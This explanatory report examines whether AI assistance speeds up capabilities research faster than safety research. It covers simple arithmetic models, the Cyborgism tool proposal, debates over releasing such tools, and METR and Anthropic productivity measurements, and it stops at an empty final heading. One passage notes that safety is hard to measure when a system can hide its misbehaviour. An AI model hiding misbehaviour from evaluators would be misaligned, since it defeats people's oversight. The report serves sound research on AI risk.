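# AI help for AI researchers and the risk of speeding up careless AI development

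## How faster AI research could shorten the time for making AI safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is inventing, training and testing AI systems. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. They suggest ideas, write and debug the code for experiments, and help researchers interpret the results. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable systems, want to automate much more of it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028 (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*).

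Some people who work on AI risk worry that using AI to speed up AI research will bring powerful and possibly uncontrollable systems sooner, leaving fewer years to learn how to make them safe. Others reply that safety researchers use the same tools and may gain as much from them, or more. The two sides disagree about how much the tools speed up safety research compared with other AI research.

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, for example through better training methods. Safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. In this report, it is mostly alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but it also includes testing and the study of what goes on inside a trained system. The two kinds of research compete for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI and to test research ideas. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan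 (2026) models a frontier lab, assuming by default that it gives half of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. The daily work of the two can be much alike, though. Both involve picking an idea, writing code, running an experiment and arguing about the result, so a tool that speeds up those steps works for either.

### Keeping a person in charge

Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still chooses the goals and judges the results, while automation means that AI does a piece of work from start to finish without a person steering it. The same use of AI can count as either, depending on how much of the work is considered. For example, when a researcher hands an afternoon's debugging to AI, the debugging is automated, but the research as a whole is augmented.

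People who worry about technological catastrophe have long favored augmentation. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies to pursue as vigorously as possible, because it can help people cope with a broad range of threats. *Cyborgism* (2023), a proposal for tools to speed up alignment researchers, makes a more specific case for augmentation over autonomous AI. An autonomous agent, an AI system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, brings its own preferences into the research, and nobody can reliably read those preferences from its network. With augmentation, the human is "the only one steering". Developers who want an AI to replace a researcher also have to make it more goal-directed and better at sticking to long plans, the same traits that would make an agent dangerous.

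Augmentation guarantees that a human directs the AI. This addresses concerns about the AI's goals, but not about who directs it or what that person wants to do. An engineer who has full control of an excellent coding assistant may still use it to rush out a system that nobody will be able to control.

"Reckless" development here means going ahead without safeguards that match the danger. Developers can be reckless without malice, whether from indifference, an honest mistake about how dangerous the system is, or fear of rivals.

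Researchers have studied fear of rivals the most. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the theory, Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In a later model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back when capabilities are hidden. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a race in which the unsafe option was faster. They responded to their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who lagged leaned more towards the unsafe option. Companies also have legal and reputational concerns, so they may behave differently. But if the pattern carries over, help that mainly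 speeds up the leader would also make the followers less careful.

Even one reckless developer may be enough to make faster AI research dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) invokes the "unilateralist's curse": when any one of several actors can act alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. The same concern is also a reason to be wary of slowing down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) welcomes the idea of more time but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. Anyone who accepts that warning has a reason to want careful labs to move fast, and Anthropic considers itself one of them.

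### The argument in premises

Put as premises, the worry runs like this:

1. AI help speeds up AI research.
2. Capabilities research gets at least its share of the extra speed.
3. Safety work then falls behind, so dangerous AI arrives before the means of making it safe.

There is now little doubt that AI help speeds up research to some degree, since a leading lab has published measurements of its own acceleration. The size of the effect is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, called the evidence mixed. It described a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18% chance that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances into two, even in scenarios where AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. The report was cautious because researchers work towards ambiguous goals and it can take a long time to learn whether a supposed improvement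 worked.

One argument for the claim about shares is that capabilities bring in customers. Another, suggested by Chan and colleagues, is that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An AI system can try thousands of changes and check whether each one raises a benchmark score. It is harder to tell whether a system has become more honest, particularly if the system can hide its misbehaviour. Chan and colleagues also point out that little data exists on whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, so for now the argument is only plausible.

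Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes two competing feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can safely use helps them make the next system safe, judge its risks, or hold back when they should. If safety work can't draw on AI labour in a comparable way, Carlsmith expects systems to become too capable to control, at least if the alignment problem is hard and nobody restrains development. The AI abilities that safety work needs might arrive too late, researchers might have too little time left to use them, or labs might not invest enough. Carlsmith still concludes that safety researchers should use AI labour as hard as they can, because refusing it would slow down only safety work.

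The third line does not strictly follow from the lines before it. If both fields speed up by the same factor, capabilities research benefits, but safety research loses no ground to it. The conclusion requires a further assumption, either that capabilities research gains more than safety research or that safety depends on something besides research. Simple arithmetic shows how these two cases differ.

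### A simple model

Say that dangerous AI is T years away at today's pace. AI help then multiplies the speed of capabilities research by a and the speed of safety research by b. Dangerous AI now arrives after T/a calendar years. In each of those years safety researchers do b years' worth of work at today's pace, so the safety work they finish in time is

T × b/a years at today's pace.

Take T = 10 and a = 2. Dangerous AI arrives in five years instead of ten, and the outcome for safety research depends on b:

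| | Calendar years left | Safety work done in time, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help (a = 1, b = 1) | 10 | 10 |
| a = 2, b = 1.3 | 5 | 6.5 |
| a = 2, b = 2 | 5 | 10 |
| a = 2, b = 3 | 5 | 15 |

With b = 1.3, safety researchers get 30% more done each year and would probably rate their tools highly, but the deadline comes so much sooner that they finish with 35% less research than they would have without AI help. With b = 3, they finish with five more years' worth of research than they would have without AI help, despite the shorter deadline. They break even when b = a. A measured gain for safety researchers therefore cannot settle the dispute unless the gain for capabilities researchers is also known.

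The formula is greatly simplified, since it holds a and b fixed, whereas better AI presumably speeds up research more. In Gan's scenario, research for a given amount of compute becomes ten times faster over the period studied. If a rises early and b catches up only later, safety researchers' most productive years may come after the deadline.

The formula also counts years of safety work rather than the protection they provide. Gan shows how much depends on the rate at which safety work reduces danger. The scenario caps the monthly chance of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control. Without protection, the final AI system would exceed that cap about 57 times over, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The lab has at most 30 months before a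 rival would overtake it. So if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no division of compute can keep both the danger under the cap and the lab ahead of its rival. Gan takes the scenario's figures from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

### What runs on the calendar

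The ratio b/a also leaves out calendar time. If both fields became twenty times faster, the formula would still give ten years' worth of safety research, but all of it would be done in six months. A legislature would have those same six months to understand the results and pass a law.

Laws, public debate and slow deliberation do not speed up with research, so they get T/a years (five in the example) whether b is 1.3 or 3. Even when both fields gain equally, everything outside the laboratory has half as much time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) likens faster technology to a slowdown in everything that does not accelerate with it. In the paper's thought experiment, the twentieth century's technology arrives ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.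 Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a riskier choice.

Some of these limits are fixed. As Anthropic observes, more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or hold an election before the constitution allows one. Other limits are more flexible. Chan and colleagues grant that fast progress may push politicians to act, and AI may help officials with analysis and drafting. But these effects seem unlikely to keep pace if *a* is large, since people must still read the drafts and agree.

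More calendar time helps if people use it to build protection, but it also has drawbacks. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing. Some side effects of a technology appear only with time, and a slower build-up gives people time to write rules and develop safeguards. But other facts emerge only when someone scales the technology up, so delay postpones learning them as well as the technology's benefits. Gan adds that an AI system already in use poses some danger every month, so spreading the same progress over more months increases exposure to that danger.

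### Why a tenfold tool gives less than a tenfold speedup

It would be a mistake to read a or b straight off a demonstration in which AI finishes a task ten times faster than a person. Research consists of many tasks, and the slow ones come to dominate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall effect:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

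If a ten-week research project consists of eight weeks of writing code, fixing it and plotting results, and two weeks of deciding what to test and checking whether the answer is right, AI that does only the first part ten times faster shrinks the eight weeks to 0.8. The project then takes 2.8 weeks, a speedup of 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did that work instantly, the other two weeks would cap the speedup at 5. At Anthropic, for example, engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck.

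By the same law, one tool can speed up two fields by different amounts. Suppose the project above is typical of capabilities research, but in alignment research only half the time goes into work that AI makes ten times faster, because the rest is hard thinking about what to look for. Then a is about 3.6 and b about 1.8, and ten years of safety work shrinks to roughly five. These shares are invented, and the real ones might favour safety, because capabilities researchers may spend much of their time waiting for large training runs on scarce chips, which a coding assistant does little to shorten.

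Adding workers speeds up research only to a point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the means to divide, coordinate and recombine the work. This matters most for problems in which each idea builds on the one before. If a theory of how to align AI needs eight years of such steps, a thousand more AI assistants may do little to speed it up, and shortening the available time from ten years to five would leave it unfinished.

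### Changing the order of arrival

The usual answer to this problem is differential technological development, a term Bostrom coined in 2002 for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. To apply it, they would need to predict a technology's effects and be able to speed up or delay its arrival.

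The aim is to raise b relative to a in the formula, but a general-purpose research assistant may raise both. Bostrom regarded developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them. Similarly, under the formula, the amount of safety research done in time does not change if b = a. But the years left for laws and public debate still fall to T/a, so a tool that helps both fields equally is neutral only if safety depends on research alone.

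## Cyborgism in 2023: tools for alignment researchers that could help everyone

In February 2023 Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher Janus published *Cyborgism*, a plan for AI tools that would speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. OpenAI had recently announced that it would hand more and more of its alignment work to automated assistants, with people mostly checking the results. Kees and Janus thought this would hasten the development of the agents they feared. They hoped to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before people lost control of it, without bringing that moment closer.

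They used base models, which are language models trained only to predict the next piece of text, without the further training that makes a model a helpful assistant. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given half a physics lecture, it writes the other half. It has no fixed goal, it loses track of what long documents are about, and its output varies widely between attempts.

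Kees and Janus argued that researchers could exploit these traits, which developers usually treat as defects. Someone looking for ideas can use the best of twenty answers, even if the worst would be unacceptable in a commercial chatbot. A model that has no memory of an earlier failed attempt can also start on the problem afresh. The person supplies what the model lacks, above all a goal and a sense of whether the text is still heading towards it.

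### What a session looks like

Janus built an interface for this work, Loom, after experimenting intensively with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Loom requests several continuations of the same passage and keeps them all as branches of a tree, so the user can return to any point and start a new branch.

*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a beginner's guide that Kees wrote with two pseudonymous co-authors, describes the routine. The user first writes an opening for the model to continue. Base models respond better to an example than to an instruction, so a question about alignment might begin as a dialogue between two researchers. The model returns five to ten continuations. The user reads them, drops the ones that go wrong and asks for more text from a promising one. After a few rounds, one or two continuations at a time are enough. If a good branch turns dull, the user can raise the temperature, which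 makes the output more random, or type half a sentence to change the text's direction. The guide also suggests taking the best branches to an assistant-style model, which reasons more reliably.

The user steers the model mostly by choosing among its continuations. The model's next words depend on all the text so far, so each choice affects everything after it. Someone who picks one of eight continuations at 20 successive points selects one of 8²⁰ (about a billion billion) possible paths without typing a word. Janus usually made the next choice within a paragraph, sometimes from as many as a hundred continuations, and the largest resulting tree was about 10,000 pages long. Some sessions developed alignment concepts, and others produced criticism from simulated researchers or imaginary comment sections for a draft.

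### Tools that fail, and tools that become agents

Kees and Janus acknowledged that the plan might not work, and their evidence was mostly anecdotal. Janus reported that GPT-3 had been too weak to help much with alignment research directly, and that the main benefit was a better feel for how such models behave. The method is also slowed by the need for a person to read all those branches. One commenter cited Amdahl's law and expected the method to speed up research by less than 50%. Kees and Janus agreed that doing existing work faster would have limited benefit. They hoped the method would make new kinds of thinking possible, which is harder to test than a speedup.

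Another danger was that useful tools would turn into agents. *Cyborgism* illustrates this with a missile. An engineer can improve its shape and aim, but the wind limits its accuracy until the engineer installs a computer that corrects its course in flight. This makes the missile much more useful, but it also means the missile does some of its own steering. There is the same incentive to make research tools more like agents, because an assistant that keeps track of the goal and corrects itself saves its user effort.

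A finished Loom tree records which continuation a skilled researcher preferred at every fork, which is roughly the data a developer would need to train a model to make those choices. Kees and Janus saw the temptation to train such a model and warned that careless work would turn into ordinary capabilities research. Yet Janus's own list of next steps included collecting human feedback and training models on it, so from the start, extending a researcher's judgement was close to copying it.

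### The weakest link

Kees and Janus worried most about the tools spreading to capabilities researchers, which they called the weakest link in their plan. They saw some protection in the differences between the two fields. They described capabilities research as relying on trial and error with quick feedback, and alignment research as wordier and more philosophical, often with no experiment to settle a dispute. A tool for thinking in prose should therefore help alignment research more.

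Kees and Janus had only limited trust in this protection. Alignment might look philosophical only because the field was young, in which case good alignment research would come to resemble capabilities research and need the same tools. Some of it already did, such as work on the mechanisms inside trained networks. Capabilities researchers might also gain a lot from thinking better, because they had got so far with so little understanding of why their methods worked. Kees and Janus concluded that people should expect any such tool to help both kinds of research unless someone found a reason it would not.

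Kees and Janus proposed barriers instead. Toolmakers could avoid public demonstrations and software that works out of the box. If that was not enough, they could keep the code secret, restrict access or abandon the project. But Kees and Janus expected these barriers to work least well for the most effective tools. As an invented example, suppose an outsider needs three months of work to get round the barriers. A tool that makes its user 10% faster would take 30 months to make up that time, so few would bother. A tool that triples a researcher's output would make it up in about six weeks.

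In practice the barriers were low. Conjecture, an alignment company whose staff helped develop cyborgism, kept its own version of Loom in-house. But by May 2023, *The Compleat Cybornaut* pointed readers to two alternatives that were easier to obtain, and predicted that the field would settle on a public one.

Restricting access to the model may work better than restricting access to the interface. A reader of *The Compleat Cybornaut* noted that OpenAI was offering the base version of GPT-4 only to selected researchers who studied alignment or AI risks. This gave them access that hobbyists and rival companies lacked, but because OpenAI owned the model, the restriction may not have kept it from the company's own capabilities researchers.

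### Should the tools be open?

In late 2024, a developer who had built such a tool published *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, a post on whether to release the code. The post gives two arguments for releasing it. One is that another interface for reading and writing would add little to capabilities research. Capabilities researchers mostly write code, for which excellent tools already existed, while alignment researchers mostly read, write and persuade.

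The other argument concerns public understanding. People judge an AI model by what they can get out of it with the interface they have, so a poor interface makes them underestimate the model. The developer put this as a rough formula:

discourse lag = model capability × (gain from the best possible interface − gain from the current one)

The larger the lag, the harder it is to persuade officials, funders and researchers that AI is dangerous. Better public tools would shrink it.

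Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, disagreed. Many people who discover how powerful AI is will want to build it, and Leake thought, without being sure, that they would do more damage than people who became frightened of AI could prevent. A single careless builder with enough capability could cause a disaster, so cautious people would have to stop every such builder. On this view, broad access to cyborg tools, insights about AI and even ordinary chatbots helps people building dangerous AI more than people trying to prevent it. Leake's main complaint about OpenAI was that it had turned its models into a mass-market product.

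The developer replied that a good cyborg tool might inspire more cyborg tools instead of more powerful models. He or she added that secrecy would eventually fail, and the public would then face a level of AI it had no chance to prepare for. Leake agreed that the knowledge would eventually get out but thought each delay gave safety work more time.

The developer was persuaded that experiments with good tools can yield insights that feed into capabilities research. The example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Users discovered the technique by playing with models, including Janus, who wrote about it in 2020. About four years later, OpenAI built it into the training of its reasoning model o1. So the kind of exploration that cyborgism recommends had already helped to uncover a technique of great value to capabilities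 research. Keeping the code secret would not have contained it, since anyone can explain the idea in a sentence.

Perhaps few capabilities researchers want a branching text editor, but they can use what its users find out. This weakens the developer's case more than the point about coding tools strengthens it. Leake's conclusion still depends on an estimate of who benefits more, which neither side had measured. The developer's own instinct was that release would be justified only if the benefit overwhelmingly favoured alignment.

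### Work that cannot be divided

An older argument goes further and implies that even a large advantage for alignment may not be enough. Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, published it as *A note about differential technological development* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in July 2022. He occasionally heard researchers argue that their work advanced capabilities but was good on balance because it advanced alignment more. Soares (2022) answered with a toy example.

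Suppose that aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten a chunk because each step depends on the one before. If four researchers start on these chunks today, one on each, they will finish in year 25. If dangerous AI arrives in year 26, they will have finished a year before it.

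A project could complete all 900 divisible person-years at once and still leave alignment unfinished when dangerous AI arrives, if it also brought that arrival forward by two years, to year 24. Researchers would have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years by then, but each of the four chunks would still lack its last year, and alignment can't succeed without that work.

Soares thought that many people could share the work of studying how existing models behave, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals had to happen in sequence. Soares pointed to the history of mathematics and physics, where a field may have to train a new generation on a half-right framework before anyone is both expert enough to see its flaws and young enough to replace it.

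The numbers are illustrative, and several readers questioned the structure behind them. One asked whether capabilities research might also have a serial part, in which case work on its divisible part would not bring dangerous AI any closer. This objection holds only if dangerous AI requires new insights. If developers can build it by scaling up and adjusting current methods, there is little serial work to delay them.

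Another reader doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. Researchers might only need methods just good enough to align the next system, which could then help align the one after it. This reader called the goal "alignment escape velocity". The idea resembles Carlsmith's hope for a feedback loop in which AI helps make AI safe. If it works, people might never have to finish the 25-year chunks themselves. But the methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, and the reader thought this would probably require an agreement not to build systems that nobody knows how to align.

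### Could AI shorten the serial part?

Soares's example treats the speed of individual thought as fixed, but Cyborgism was an attempt to increase it. Kees and Janus imagined the model as a widely read visitor who looks over the shoulders of some students, recognises the structure of their problem and helps them get unstuck. If that help cuts a researcher's delay from two months to a day, the chain of steps takes less time even though nobody has joined the team.

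To find how much the time needed for serial thought would have to shorten, suppose AI multiplies the speed of capabilities research by *a*, as in the previous section's model, and the speed of serial thought by *c*. Dangerous AI then arrives in year 26/*a*, and the researchers finish their chunks in year 25/*c*.

| Capabilities speed (*a*) | Serial thought (*c*) | Dangerous AI arrives | Chunks finished | Result |
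|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | year 26 | year 25 | 1 year to spare |
| 2 | 1 | year 13 | year 25 | 12 years late |
| 2 | 1.5 | year 13 | year 16.7 | 3.7 years late |
| 2 | 2 | year 13 | year 12.5 | half a year to spare |

Serial thought has to speed up almost exactly as much as capabilities research, and gains elsewhere can't make up for a shortfall. If *c* = 1.5 and AI also speeds up the 900 person-years of divisible work tenfold, the whole programme needs about 157 person-years of effort instead of 1,000, an average speedup of more than six. Safety research has then gained three times as much as capabilities research, but it still finishes 3.7 years late.

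Early experience suggested that *c* was lagging. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), Abram Demski, who works on mathematical theories of agents, compared AI help with programming to AI help with alignment research. Both programming and Demski's research involve turning loose descriptions into a formal language. Models wrote flawed code but could correct it once Demski pointed out the errors. On alignment theory they produced "garbage", mostly by agreeing with Demski and repeating Demski's points. This was one person's impression, and Demski offered an alternative explanation, which was that AI helps beginners more than experts and Demski may have been closer to a beginner at programming.

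Models have improved enormously since then, but better models need not speed up every step. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued in March that AI was rapidly taking over technical execution, but that alignment was held back by the difficulty of turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which questions mattered. AI could suggest formal versions of a concern, but a person still had to judge whether they captured it, and Africa did not expect that to change within 18 months. Even if a system can prove very hard theorems, researchers may still not know which theorem to ask for.

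The slow replacement of one generation by the next may be easier to shorten than it looks. A model has no career invested in the old framework, and each new session starts without assumptions from earlier ones. But it learned from text that people wrote within that framework. Whether it can reason beyond the framework probably determines how far *c* can rise.

### After agents took over the work

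Kees and Janus had hoped that researchers could get a great deal from AI without making it more agent-like. The leading labs built more agent-like AI instead. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. A Loom user steers the model every paragraph or so, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may have four or more agents running at once and can't read along with all of them.

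People still steer the work, but less often and less closely. OpenAI reports that its staff still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. Over the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The share of such tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, as EconoTimes (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*.

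Safety researchers have moved in the same direction. After making the case for using AI labour, Carlsmith wrote an essay on automating alignment research itself. Some researchers still favour partnership between people and AI, though not only for safety work. Clark reports in the newsletter *Import AI* that researchers at Meta consider self-improving AI dangerous and propose AI that is better at doing AI research with people. Like cyborgism, their proposal keeps people involved, but it would speed up AI research in general.

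All this has changed the case for keeping cyborg tools secret. A lab with thousands of agent-hours available gains little from a public copy of Loom, so the developer's claim that capabilities researchers already have good tools is stronger now than it was in 2024. Help with questions that have no answer key is still scarce, and this was the help Kees and Janus most wanted to provide. But *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) argues that capabilities research is short of it too. AI systems' weak judgement on messy conceptual questions holds them back in both fields, and a technique that improved their judgement in philosophy would probably also improve it in the design of more powerful AI.

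## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up programmers and researchers

The people who argued over cyborg tools disagreed about whom AI would speed up more, but none of them had measured how much it sped anyone up. The first measurements were of programmers. Much of AI research is writing code, and it is easier to time someone fixing a bug than someone looking for a better theory. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, ran a randomised trial in early 2025. Within a year, AI had become so useful to programmers that the same trial design no longer worked.

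### A slowdown with the tools of early 2025

The trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) involved 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

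Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI on each task. Listing the tasks before the coin flip mattered because people may choose different work when they can use AI, and the two sets of tasks would then not be comparable.

The programmers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 jobs, which took about two hours each on average. On 136 of the jobs, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were leading models then but are far behind now. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a model released a year later managed 12-hour tasks.

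Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger cuts, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning specialists.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code it produced. They also knew a great deal about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI could not use it. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code. The trial is therefore a poor guide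 to what AI does for programmers now. The mismatch between what people believed and the measured times is still relevant, because so much of the later evidence consists of people's beliefs.

### A follow-up that missed the keenest users

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

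METR considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without it, and a growing number of programmers declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

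Even one missing job can change the result a lot. For example, a programmer might have nine jobs that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI appears to save 5% of the time if the programmer submits only the first nine jobs, but about half if the programmer submits all ten.

METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data gave only very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, started from an overall speedup of 6% and raised it to about 20% by deliberately choosing assumptions that favoured AI. The true speedup could be higher still, because nobody can recover the times for jobs that programmers never submitted. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once, because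 they often worked on something else while they waited.

### Asking technical workers about value

Surveys avoid the problem of making people work without AI, but they depend on respondents' judgement. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, carried out between February and April. Respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students.

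METR asked people about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. For value, it asked three questions: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of the value questions, people estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

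About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. That fits with a large gain, but METR regarded it as weak evidence. Employees may not know what the tools are worth to their employer, who gets most of the benefit, and some respondents named sums larger than their estimated salary.

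### Anthropic's fourfold estimate and Greenblatt's reply

Most of METR's respondents did not work at a frontier lab. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its own research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with the model as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have considered the definition carefully and because METR had shown that such estimates can run high.

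Anthropic had first published the result in April, with few details of the survey, in its system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The company wrote that the figure was consistent with its own experience, and also estimated that its overall progress had less than doubled.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "four times" meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) tests the figure against a stricter measure, serial labor acceleration. This is how much faster every employee would have to work without AI, in meetings and while thinking as well as while coding, to be as useful to Anthropic as having the AI. A figure of 4 would mean that AI was as useful as having everyone do four hours' work in one.

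Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, and guessed that the real figure was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. The guess was imprecise and based on judgement rather than a new measurement. Greenblatt believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in some detail would also put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it were 4, Greenblatt would expect AI that can automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

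Greenblatt also distinguished between serial and parallel labor acceleration, which measure the AI's help as the equivalent increase in everyone's speed and in the number of staff, respectively. Since extra workers help only up to a point, hiring four times as many people helps much less than making everyone four times faster. An answer of "four" therefore describes a smaller gain if the person was thinking of extra colleagues rather than speed.

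### More code, more work and more value

The amount of code written is the simplest measure of output, but it can rise while productivity falls. In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a job was forecast to take, even though the jobs took them longer. The extra lines may have included useful tests or documentation.

Anthropic's staff were adding about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had AI tools that could run code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what this implied for research as a whole. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding and that AI had sped up nothing else. In a standard economic model, research output then rises by

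8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times.

The exponent is the share of time that went to coding. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work, so the amount of code they choose to write is some evidence of its value. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would shift time away from coding. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI made them at least 20 times faster at it, which would free many hours for everything else. If code can replace much of the other work, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speedup would be enough. Kwa's estimate stays between about 2.7 and 3.1 in both cases.

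The estimate is more sensitive to code quality. If AI needs nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, and helps less with the most important code, the range drops to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa settled on about 2.5, well above Greenblatt's 1.55, but noted that others at METR disagreed. Kwa's calculation assumes that researchers write extra code because it is worth the time, but they may write it because doing so has become easy or fun.

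People with AI also take on different work. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half changing code. Before AI, each document and each code change takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. With AI, each code change takes half an hour, so the engineer finishes four documents and eight code changes.

The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes eight with it, a speedup of 50%. The gain in value lies between the two, because the first measure leaves out the benefit of switching to work that has become faster, and the second counts each extra code change as worth a full hour. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so that having more of one makes the other more valuable, it rises by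 41%.

The gap widens as AI improves. In a second example, a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it:

| | Speedup on old work | Gain in value | Speedup on new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Code changes five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

"Cadillac task" is METR's term for a job that people do only because it takes little effort with AI. A possible example comes from Anthropic, where Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate implies an enormous speedup, but Anthropic counts the fixes among work that would not have happened without AI, which suggests that the company did not think they were worth four years of an engineer's time.

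Minor jobs that AI speeds up still have some value. Kwa points out that if AI makes such a job 25 times faster and a researcher sensibly chooses to do it, each hour the job would have taken without AI must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of the manual coding the researcher would otherwise have done. So a researcher may truthfully report a twentyfold speedup on a day's tasks yet have produced only slightly more value.

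Anthropic tried to exclude this effect from its poll by asking about projects that people would have worked on regardless. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think about their current tasks. If so, the median of 4 is more comparable to METR's speed figure of 3 than to its value figures, and the two surveys' results differ less than they first appear to.

### How far to correct people's estimates

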